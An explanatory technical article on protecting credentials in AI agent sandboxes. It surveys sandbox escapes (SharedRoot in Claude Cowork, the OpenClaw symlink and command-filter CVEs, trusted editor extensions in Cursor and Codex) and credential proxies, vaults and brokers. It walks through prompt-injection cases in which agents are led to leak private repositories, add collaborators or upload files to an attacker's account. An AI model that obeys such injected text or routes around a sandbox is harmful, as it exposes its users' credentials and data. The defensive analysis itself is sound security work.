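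On July 23, Accomplish AI disclosed an attack on Claude Cowork that it called SharedRoot. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* reports that Cowork's virtual machine had a writable mount of the Mac's whole filesystem. Only root, the virtual machine's administrator account, was supposed to have access to the mount. The researchers used a Linux kernel flaw to become root, and could then read SSH keys and cloud credentials on the Mac. They estimated that about 500,000 Mac users had been exposed.

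The researchers didn't need to break the hypervisor because the mount already connected the virtual machine to the Mac's files, and only the virtual machine's Linux kernel controlled access to the mount. If Cowork had mounted just the selected folder, the same kernel flaw would have exposed that folder and little else. It isn't clear why Anthropic's description from May differs. The design may have changed, or the description may have covered only what an ordinary user inside the virtual machine could open.

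Anthropic closed the report as "informative" without a direct fix. The next version of Cowork ran in the cloud by default, which avoids the problem for most users. The Next Web says that people who still run it locally remain exposed unless they harden the configuration themselves. By October, according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, local sessions were available only on existing desktop installations, and on the Pro and Max plans only for tasks that users had started on the device before October 6.

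A cloud session can open local files only through the desktop app, and only in folders the user has connected. The tokens for connected services stay outside the session's sandbox, but Anthropic's servers process any local files the agent opens.

### OpenClaw: a file that changed after the check

OpenClaw's OpenShell sandbox was supposed to let an agent read only the files in an allowed folder. It checked that the requested path was inside that folder, then opened the file in a separate step. Between the two steps, an attacker could replace the file with a symbolic link, which redirects a program to another location. OpenClaw would then read the file at that location, which could be outside the allowed folder and contain credentials.

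Cyera's *Four New OpenClaw Vulnerabilities* describes this flaw, CVE-2026-44113. An attacker first had to run code inside the sandbox, which they could do through a malicious skill. The fix keeps hold of the exact file OpenClaw opened and verifies its real location, so changing the name afterwards has no effect. Based on its experience building Cowork, Anthropic similarly advises that programs follow symbolic links before checking a path. That alone doesn't close the timing gap if the program later opens the file by name again.

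Cyera found three other flaws at the same time:

- CVE-2026-44112 was the equivalent problem for writing. It could let an attacker change OpenClaw's settings or plant a program outside the sandbox.
- CVE-2026-44115 was in a command filter. A command could pass the check as ordinary text, and the shell would then replace a variable's name with its value. The output could contain an API key.
- CVE-2026-44118 allowed a local process with a valid token to claim that it belonged to OpenClaw's owner. OpenClaw checked the token but not the claim, so the process could change security settings.

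Cyera reported all four on April 22, 2026, and OpenClaw published fixes the next day. Users who haven't updated since then don't have them.

### Trusted programs that run the agent's files

A sandbox can enforce its rules correctly and still fail to protect tokens, because other programs use files the agent writes. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, July 2026) describes such problems in Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Google's Antigravity. All three researchers work for Pillar Security, which sells monitoring for these risks, but the vendors accepted the findings as real flaws.

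In one case, a sandboxed agent in Cursor was allowed to modify the project's Python interpreter. Cursor's Python extension, which runs outside the sandbox, starts the interpreters it finds in the project to identify them. It ran the modified one with the user's full permissions. A program started this way can read every token file that the sandbox hides from the agent.

The other findings had related causes. Some products treated project settings as harmless data even though the settings could start programs. Codex allowed `git show` without approval because the command normally only displays information, but certain arguments made it do other things. Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI could reach Docker's background service, which could do things the agents weren't allowed to do. Antigravity's macOS sandbox allowed everything its rules didn't forbid, and the rules had gaps.

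Cursor fixed the flaws specific to its product, and OpenAI fixed the `git show` flaw and paid a bounty for it. Cohen and colleagues also list the Docker problem as fixed, but they list no fix for either of the two Antigravity reports. Google accepted those reports as valid but lowered their rating because it considered the attacks difficult.

Claude Code and Codex now block sandboxed commands from changing some of these files, even in projects the agent is allowed to write to. Claude Code protects its own settings, the `.vscode` folder and Git's hooks, among others. Codex protects the `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` folders. Neither list includes a project's Python interpreter. Running the editor's extensions in the same container as the agent is safer, because a modified interpreter then starts inside the container.

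### When protection blocks ordinary work

Hiding any file may block a task that needs it. If the sandbox hides the `~/.ssh` folder, Git can't read the SSH keys stored there. Zhong and colleagues found reports of users turning off all protection after sandboxes blocked test suites and access to graphics processors. Gemini CLI's ban on files outside the project had a similar effect, because agents couldn't install packages or edit the user's settings.

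Asking the user for permission every time isn't a good alternative. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of Claude Code's requests and paid less attention as the requests accumulated. In 80 of the 290 reports, the user had turned on automatic approval or was approving requests out of fatigue. A sandbox can reduce this problem because the harness doesn't have to ask about commands that stay within the sandbox's limits. Anthropic measured 84% fewer prompts after introducing one.

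The remaining prompts often appear when the sandbox has blocked something, and the easiest response is to allow it to run outside the sandbox. In the 11 tasks with hidden damage, Codex's sandbox blocked the command and Codex asked to rerun it outside. The prompt didn't show which files the command would change, so Zhong and colleagues expected most users to approve.

Some official fixes have the same weakness. GitHub's command-line client, `gh`, may fail inside Claude Code's sandbox on a Mac because it can't verify secure connections. Anthropic suggests a rule that runs all `gh` commands outside the sandbox, where `gh` has the user's full access and its stored credentials. If a tool needs only one more folder or network address, Anthropic recommends allowing access to it and keeping the tool in the sandbox. This takes longer to set up, but the weather script gains access to one more folder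 at most, and the token files stay hidden.

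## Keeping tokens outside the agent's sandbox

Hiding the token files from the weather script also hides them from Git and `gh`, which need them. A credential proxy avoids this conflict by keeping the token outside the sandbox, so the agent can push code or read a calendar without having the token.

By late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, GitHub and Docker all offered some form of this design. It can stop a script from copying a token, but a misled agent or a malicious script may still be able to use the token through the proxy.

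### One request through a credential proxy

Suppose Alice runs the coding agent on a hosted service and asks it to open a pull request in her `shop` repository. The service keeps her GitHub token in its vault, a protected store for credentials.

1. A program in the sandbox prepares a web request to GitHub. Where the token would normally go, it puts a meaningless placeholder or nothing at all.
2. The sandbox has no other route to the internet, so the request goes to the proxy. The proxy identifies the session from a token sent with the request or from the network connection.
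3. The proxy checks the request against the policy for that session.
4. If the policy allows the request, the proxy fetches Alice's GitHub token from the vault and puts it in the request's header.
5. The proxy sends the request to GitHub, which opens the pull request.
6. The proxy passes GitHub's reply back to the sandbox. The reply contains the pull request's number and address, but not the token.

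Anthropic's *How agent identity works* describes the check in step 3 for Claude Tag, an agent that works in Slack channels. If a request's destination matches a connection that an administrator has set up, the proxy attaches that connection's credential. If the administrator or the network settings allow the destination without a credential, the proxy forwards the request unchanged. It blocks all other requests.

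The proxy has to decrypt an encrypted request before it can add a token. The provider therefore configures the sandbox to trust the proxy's certificates, so programs there encrypt their requests for the proxy. The proxy adds the token and encrypts each request again for GitHub, which means the provider can read this traffic. Claude Tag's proxy handles only ordinary web traffic, so an agent can't use it for SSH or a database's own protocol.

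### A request to allow and a request to refuse

Suppose a stranger uses a prompt injection in a bug report to tell Alice's agent to give the stranger access to `shop`. The table compares the resulting request with the one Alice wanted, under a policy that lists the permitted actions.

| | Open a pull request | Add the stranger to the project |
|---|---|---|
| Request | `POST /repos/alice/shop/pulls` | `PUT /repos/alice/shop/collaborators/mallory` |
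| Session | Alice's | Alice's |
| Destination | `api.github.com`, allowed | `api.github.com`, allowed |
| Action | on the list | not on the list |
| Credential | the proxy fetches it | stays in the vault |
| Result | GitHub opens the pull request | the proxy returns an error |

These two requests differ only in their action. A proxy that checked only the destination would attach the token to both, and GitHub would add the stranger if the token had permission.

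In an NVIDIA tutorial on running Claude Code in a sandbox, the proxy blocked a `PUT` request because the policy let the agent read from GitHub's API but not write to it. That policy would also block Alice's pull request, because opening one is a write. A useful policy has to allow some writes and block others, which takes more work to set up. In the tutorial, Claude read the proxy's log and explained that the policy, not the token's permissions, had caused the failure. Without that explanation, a user might replace the token with a more powerful one.

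### How Anthropic split up Managed Agents

Claude Managed Agents is a service for running agents on Anthropic's computers, released as a public beta in April 2026. Anthropic originally put the harness, the session log and the sandbox in one container. This made file edits simple, but it also put the credentials in the same container as the code Claude wrote. Anthropic explains that a prompt injection "only had to convince Claude to read its own environment". An attacker who got the tokens could start new sessions without the original restrictions and give them work.

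Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* notes that harnesses often run in the same container as the files they work on.

Anthropic considered giving the agent narrower tokens, but it didn't want to rely on assumptions about what Claude couldn't do with a limited token, since newer models might find a way. It separated the parts instead:

- **The harness** runs outside the container, calls the model and decides where to send each tool call.
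- **The sandbox** runs Claude's code. The harness sends it the name of a tool and an input, and gets text back.
- **The session log** records every event and stays outside both the harness and the sandbox.

Most of Anthropic's reasons for the change concerned reliability. When the single container failed, the session was lost, and engineers couldn't easily inspect a stuck container because it often held user data. Now the harness can replace a failed sandbox, and if the harness itself fails, a new one can continue from the log. Sessions also start faster because they no longer wait for a container they may not need. The median wait for the first output fell by roughly 60%.

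The separation protects tokens because a program in the sandbox can no longer read the harness's files, environment or memory.

### Vault credentials and placeholders

For MCP tools, a developer stores a user's token in the vault with the address of the MCP server. When Claude calls a tool on that server, a proxy finds the matching credential and adds it to the request, so neither the sandbox nor the harness receives the token. According to Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults*, the service never returns stored secrets to the developer and can renew expired access tokens automatically.

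Command-line tools were harder to support. An earlier developer reference, *Managed Agents*, listed `aws`, `gcloud` and `stripe` among the tools that couldn't yet log in from the sandbox. It warned developers not to put keys in prompts as a workaround, because the keys would remain in the session's history.

Anthropic has since added placeholders for such tools. Suppose Alice's vault contains a key for Notion, a note-taking service, and the proxy may send that key only to `api.notion.com`. A program that reads `NOTION_API_KEY` in the sandbox gets a placeholder, and the proxy replaces it with the real key when the program contacts Notion. If the weather script sends the variable to its author's server, the author gets only the useless placeholder.

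That protection depends on the list of hosts for which the proxy inserts the key. If a developer lets the proxy insert it for any host, Anthropic warns that the sandbox's network policy is the only limit on where the key can go. If that policy also allows any host, the weather script can send the placeholder to its author, and the proxy will fill in the real key.

Placeholders also don't work for every program:

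- A program that checks the key's format may reject the placeholder.
- A program that uses the key to compute a signature, as Amazon's cloud tools do, produces an invalid one.
- If a program exchanges the key for a session token, the new token arrives in the sandbox unhidden, because the proxy replaces secrets only in outgoing requests. Anthropic advises developers to make the exchange themselves and put the result in the vault.

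A key can also leak through the body of a request, which carries its main content. For example, a prompt injection could make the agent write a Notion page containing the placeholder. If the proxy replaces placeholders in request bodies, it will put the real key into the page, where the agent or another reader can see it. Anthropic calls the body "the broader exposure surface" and recommends replacing placeholders only in headers if the service allows it. Developers have to set this themselves, because the proxy replaces placeholders in both headers and bodies by default.

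### Whether sandbox code can read the Git token

Managed Agents handles Git tokens separately from the vault. The developer supplies a GitHub token with the repository, and the service copies the repository into the sandbox before Claude starts. Anthropic wrote in April that the service makes this copy with the token and then "wire[s] it into the local git remote", so the agent can push and pull without handling the token.

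This description leaves room for doubt. A Git remote is the saved address of a repository, normally in a plaintext file called `.git/config`. People often put a token directly in that address, and any program that can read the file can copy the token. In *How Secure Are Claude Managed Agents?*, hi120ki understood Anthropic to mean that the token was embedded in the remote, but concluded that code in the sandbox couldn't reach it. These two claims can't both be true if the remote is an ordinary Git remote.

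The developer reference *Managed Agents* says that the access token is "never placed inside the container" and that a Git proxy on Anthropic's side adds it after a request leaves the sandbox, so code in the sandbox can't read it. Anthropic describes a similar method for Claude Code on the web, where the sandbox has a restricted credential and a proxy exchanges it for the user's real GitHub token.

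According to the documentation, then, the token doesn't enter the sandbox, but nobody seems to have published a test of this. The reference documentation is a copy in a third-party software package. Anthropic's *Accessing GitHub*, the current official guide, states only that the service's API won't return the token. A developer who wants to be sure can attach a test repository with a disposable token and search the sandbox's files and environment for it.

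An agent uses both systems to open a pull request. It pushes its changes through the Git proxy, then opens the pull request through GitHub's MCP server with a credential from the vault. A developer therefore has to limit the permissions of two credentials, even if both come from the same GitHub account.

### GitHub Agentic Workflows

GitHub Agentic Workflows runs agents in GitHub Actions, the setting of the Comment and Control attacks, but its designers assumed that an attacker might take over the agent. GitHub's *Under the hood*, from March 2026, describes separate containers for the main parts:

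- **The agent** has no API key for its model and no credentials for MCP servers. It can reach the internet only through a firewall with a list of allowed domains.
- **The MCP gateway** starts the MCP servers and is the only part that can read their credentials.
- **The model proxy** adds the API key to requests for the model's provider.

The agent also needs compilers and other programs from the host, the virtual machine that runs the job. GitHub mounts the host's whole filesystem read-only in the agent's container, then covers selected paths with empty folders. The agent can use the installed programs without seeing the files under those paths.

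Only the masking protects tokens, and only in the places GitHub covered. GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes a somewhat different setup, in which the agent can read some system folders and can read and write to the host's home folder and `/tmp`. Many tools save their logins in the home folder, so an earlier step in the same job could leave a credential there. Developers should check what earlier steps save before starting the agent.

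GitHub also holds the agent's changes until it has finished:

1. The agent reads from GitHub through a read-only MCP server. Its proposed issues, comments and pull requests go into a buffer.
2. After the agent exits, automatic checks reject kinds of changes that the workflow's author didn't allow, enforce limits such as three pull requests per run, and remove secrets and unwanted web addresses.
3. A separate AI agent with no write access looks for leaked secrets and malicious code. If it finds a threat, the workflow stops.
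4. Otherwise, separate jobs with write permission publish the changes.

These checks give GitHub a chance to catch a token before anyone outside can read it. In Comment and Control, the agents published the stolen credentials themselves. The checks can still miss a secret, and an attacker may be able to mislead the reviewing agent too.

### Adding a credential or issuing a temporary one

Cloud providers can add credentials at the edge of the sandbox's network without changing the agent's code. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes this for Vercel Sandbox, which customers can use in place of Anthropic's own sandbox. Vercel's firewall adds the credential to a request as it leaves, so the credential never enters the sandbox.

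Google's version for its Gemini agents works with existing tools such as `gh`. Schmid (2026) explains in *Building Managed Agents That Use GitHub Without Exposing Your Token* that the agent sets its GitHub token to "dummy", which passes the check `gh` makes before it runs. A proxy then inserts the real token. Docker offers a local version that would suit the example laptop. Its proxy runs outside the sandbox and can fetch a key from a password manager only when it needs one.

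A credential broker gives the agent a real token that soon expires. In *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy*, written for the security training organization SANS, Hartman proposes a broker with two parts. One decides whether to approve a request but has no credentials, and the other issues credentials only with a signed approval from the first.

Hartman's example is an agent that reads performance data from Amazon's cloud, queries a database, creates Jira tickets and posts to Slack. To read the performance data, it gets a token as follows:

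1. The agent proves its identity with a SPIFFE certificate and tells the broker what it needs.
2. The deciding part checks that the agent may read this data and that the request fits its normal behavior.
3. The issuing part creates a token that can only read performance data and expires after 60 seconds.
4. The agent uses the token. For the database, it has to ask again.

If an attacker steals the agent's credentials at step 4, they get one short-lived, read-only token instead of four long-lived credentials. A minute can still be enough for an automated attack like Adversa's, so Hartman's design also uses DPoP to bind each token to the agent's key.

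Hartman argues that the attacker can't move on to the database, Jira or Slack because those tokens don't exist yet, but this holds only if the attacker has just a copy of the first token. An attacker who still controls the agent can ask the broker for the database token, and the broker may approve because the agent normally queries that database.

The broker requires a person's approval for riskier requests. It also leaves fake credentials, called canaries, where an attacker would find them. If anyone tries to use one, the broker cancels the agent's tokens and alerts the security team. The design is an early draft of a proposed internet standard, and Hartman reports no tests of it.

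| | Credential added at the network boundary | Broker with temporary tokens |
|---|---|---|
| What the sandbox receives | a placeholder or nothing | a real token with a short lifetime |
| What a script can copy | nothing that works elsewhere | a token that soon expires |
| What the policy checks | each request, if the proxy supports it | each request for a token |
| Programs that sign requests | usually fail | can work if the broker issues a suitable key |
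| Main requirement | the proxy can read the traffic | the service accepts temporary credentials |

A broker can't issue a narrower token for a service that accepts only a permanent API key. The broker would have to make the request itself, as a credential proxy does.

### What outside testers found

Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes the most detailed public test. In April, Pluto created an agent, allowed it to contact only `api.github.com`, and ran commands inside its sandbox.

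| What Pluto tried | What happened |
|---|---|
| Read the environment variables | Found the token that the sandbox uses to identify itself to the network proxy |
| Use that token from another container | The proxy refused it |
| Remove the proxy settings and connect directly | The sandbox couldn't look up addresses, and a firewall blocked direct connections |
| Contact the cloud provider's metadata address, a common source of machine credentials | The network dropped the traffic |

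The proxy token doesn't give access to GitHub or any other outside service. But it contains the customer's organization ID, the session ID and the list of allowed destinations, and an attacker can learn from that list where data can go. The copy that Pluto published was valid for four hours.

Pluto had allowed one destination, but the token listed seven because Anthropic had added six for its own operations. Pluto also found that a new agent had unrestricted internet access by default and could use all eight built-in tools without asking for permission. Developers therefore had to turn on many of the available protections.

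Pluto calls the vault the platform's strongest security feature because stored credentials never enter the sandbox. It cites Anthropic's description for this, and its list of verified results doesn't include an attempt to extract a vault credential. Its tests support the claim that programs couldn't get around the proxy, but they are weaker evidence about the vault. Pluto also ran them before Anthropic documented placeholders for command-line tools.

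In January, the security company PromptArmor found a way to get files out of Claude Cowork. *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) describes how the attack used Anthropic's API address, which Cowork had to allow. PromptArmor gave the agent an API key from the attacker's Anthropic account and had it upload the user's files to that account. The proxy checked only the destination, so it let the files through.

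Anthropic fixed this with another proxy that accepts only the session's own token for requests to Anthropic's API. The company concluded that allowing a domain means allowing everything a program can do there. A policy for GitHub has the same problem if it doesn't distinguish Alice's account from an attacker's.

An administrator account inside a sandbox doesn't reveal tokens that exist only outside it. derivai's *Inside Claude Tag for Slack* reports that questions to Claude could reveal a shell with administrator rights, the network layout and how the sandbox handles credentials. Anthropic replied that this was working as designed. These details may still help someone plan an attack.

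### How a misled agent misuses the proxy

An attacker can still trick an agent behind a credential proxy into misusing its access, which is known as the confused deputy problem. The proxy identifies the agent's session and attaches the correct credential, even though the request serves the attacker instead of the user.

Noma Security got an agent in GitHub Agentic Workflows to leak content from a private repository. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) reports that an attacker needed only to post an issue in a public repository. In Noma's test, the issue contained instructions for the agent to read a private repository and publish what it found. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* reports that the agent posted the private README file as a public comment.

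Noma didn't need to steal a token, because the agent already had permission to read the private repository. Checking the comment before posting it didn't prevent the leak either. A README often contains no passwords or suspicious links, and posting comments is a normal task for such an agent.

The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reports Noma's view that no code fix exists. GitHub can't reliably stop a model from following a false instruction, but it can limit the damage. In March, GitHub announced plans for rules based on whether a repository is public or private, which could stop an agent that has read private files from posting in public. Until those rules are in place, the safest setting is to deny private repository access to any agent that reads strangers' issues.

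A program that can contact the proxy directly doesn't need to mislead the agent. If the weather script runs in the same sandbox as the coding agent, it can send its own request to GitHub, and a proxy that identifies only the session will attach Alice's token. This is ambient authority again, though limited to the requests the proxy allows. GitHub warns that its model proxy doesn't check which program in the agent's container is calling. A malicious script there could use the model at the owner's expense without access to the API key. Each skill therefore still needs its own sandbox and identity at the proxy.

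### Using another person's vault

A proxy can also use the wrong person's credential if someone attaches the wrong vault to a session. hi120ki describes how this could happen in Managed Agents:

1. Alice and Bob work in the same Anthropic workspace, and each saves a Notion token in a separate vault.
2. Bob has an API key for the workspace. He starts a session and enters the ID of Alice's vault.
3. The proxy finds Alice's Notion token and uses it for Bob's requests.
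4. Bob can now read and change pages that Notion would normally show only to Alice.

Anthropic's console displays a warning that anyone with API access to the workspace can use a stored credential this way. Bob can still use the token even though the vault hides it from him. hi120ki's solution is to give ordinary users a separate website where they can save only their own credentials. The program behind it identifies the user from their login and chooses the vault, so Bob can't enter Alice's ID.

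When a team deliberately shares an agent, its members may also share the agent's access. Like a shared OpenClaw agent, Claude Tag has the same access in a Slack channel no matter who asks. *Managed Agent Platforms* (Levi, 2026) reports a warning from OpenAI that if someone publishes a workspace agent connected to their personal account, other people may be able to act through that account. Anthropic and OpenAI both offer service accounts for shared agents, so the team at least doesn't have to use anyone's personal access.

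A vault may also be unable to narrow a token's permissions. hi120ki points out that if Alice's Slack token can both read and write, Anthropic's vault can't make it read-only. She has to request fewer permissions when she first connects Slack. A developer can block the agent's writing tools, but this doesn't change the token's permissions.

### Secrets in replies and stolen proxy tokens

A proxy that keeps its own token out of replies can still pass on other secrets. For example, if the agent makes a legitimate request to a cloud provider for a server's settings, and those settings include a database password, the password enters the conversation and the session log. A filter on replies can catch secrets in known formats, but it has the same gaps as the transcript filters described earlier. It is safer for the proxy to return only the fields the task needs.

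The sandbox's own proxy token can also leak. Pluto found one but couldn't use it from another container, which makes the token much less useful to a thief elsewhere. If a proxy accepts such a token from anywhere, a thief can use the victim's credentials through the proxy without seeing them, until the token expires or the owner cancels it.

Managed Agents customers who run the sandbox on their own machines also need to protect the environment key that those machines use to collect tasks and return results. Anthropic's *Security model* advises keeping this key out of sandbox images and environment files. Anthropic may notice unusual activity, but it can't know that someone has copied the key. If the customer revokes the key, it stops working at the next request.

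### One store for many credentials

A credential proxy replaces many copies of credentials with one store that an attacker has more reason to target. Hartman gives the example of LiteLLM, a program that many companies use to send requests to different AI providers and that often holds API keys for all of them. In March 2026, attackers compromised LiteLLM and collected AI keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and SSH keys. The attack affected an estimated 500,000 corporate identities.

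Hartman uses this case to argue for a broker, but a broker also has to protect valuable credentials. Separating approval from storage helps if an attacker takes over only the part that approves requests. An attacker who takes over the part that stores the credentials may be able to copy them without approval.

A company's own proxy can also be a weak point. In the PromptArmor attack, the virtual machine worked as intended, but the proxy Anthropic had built failed. Attackers and researchers have tested widely used isolation software for years, while a company's own proxy may be only a few months old. A smaller proxy with fewer functions is easier to check, and separate vaults for each customer limit the loss if someone breaks into one.

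A central store makes credentials easier to replace. Managed Agents checks periodically for changes, so running sessions get the replacement without a restart. OpenAI, by contrast, tells developers to start a new session after changing a placeholder's secret. It also warns that deleting a credential from the vault neither stops a running session nor revokes the original token.
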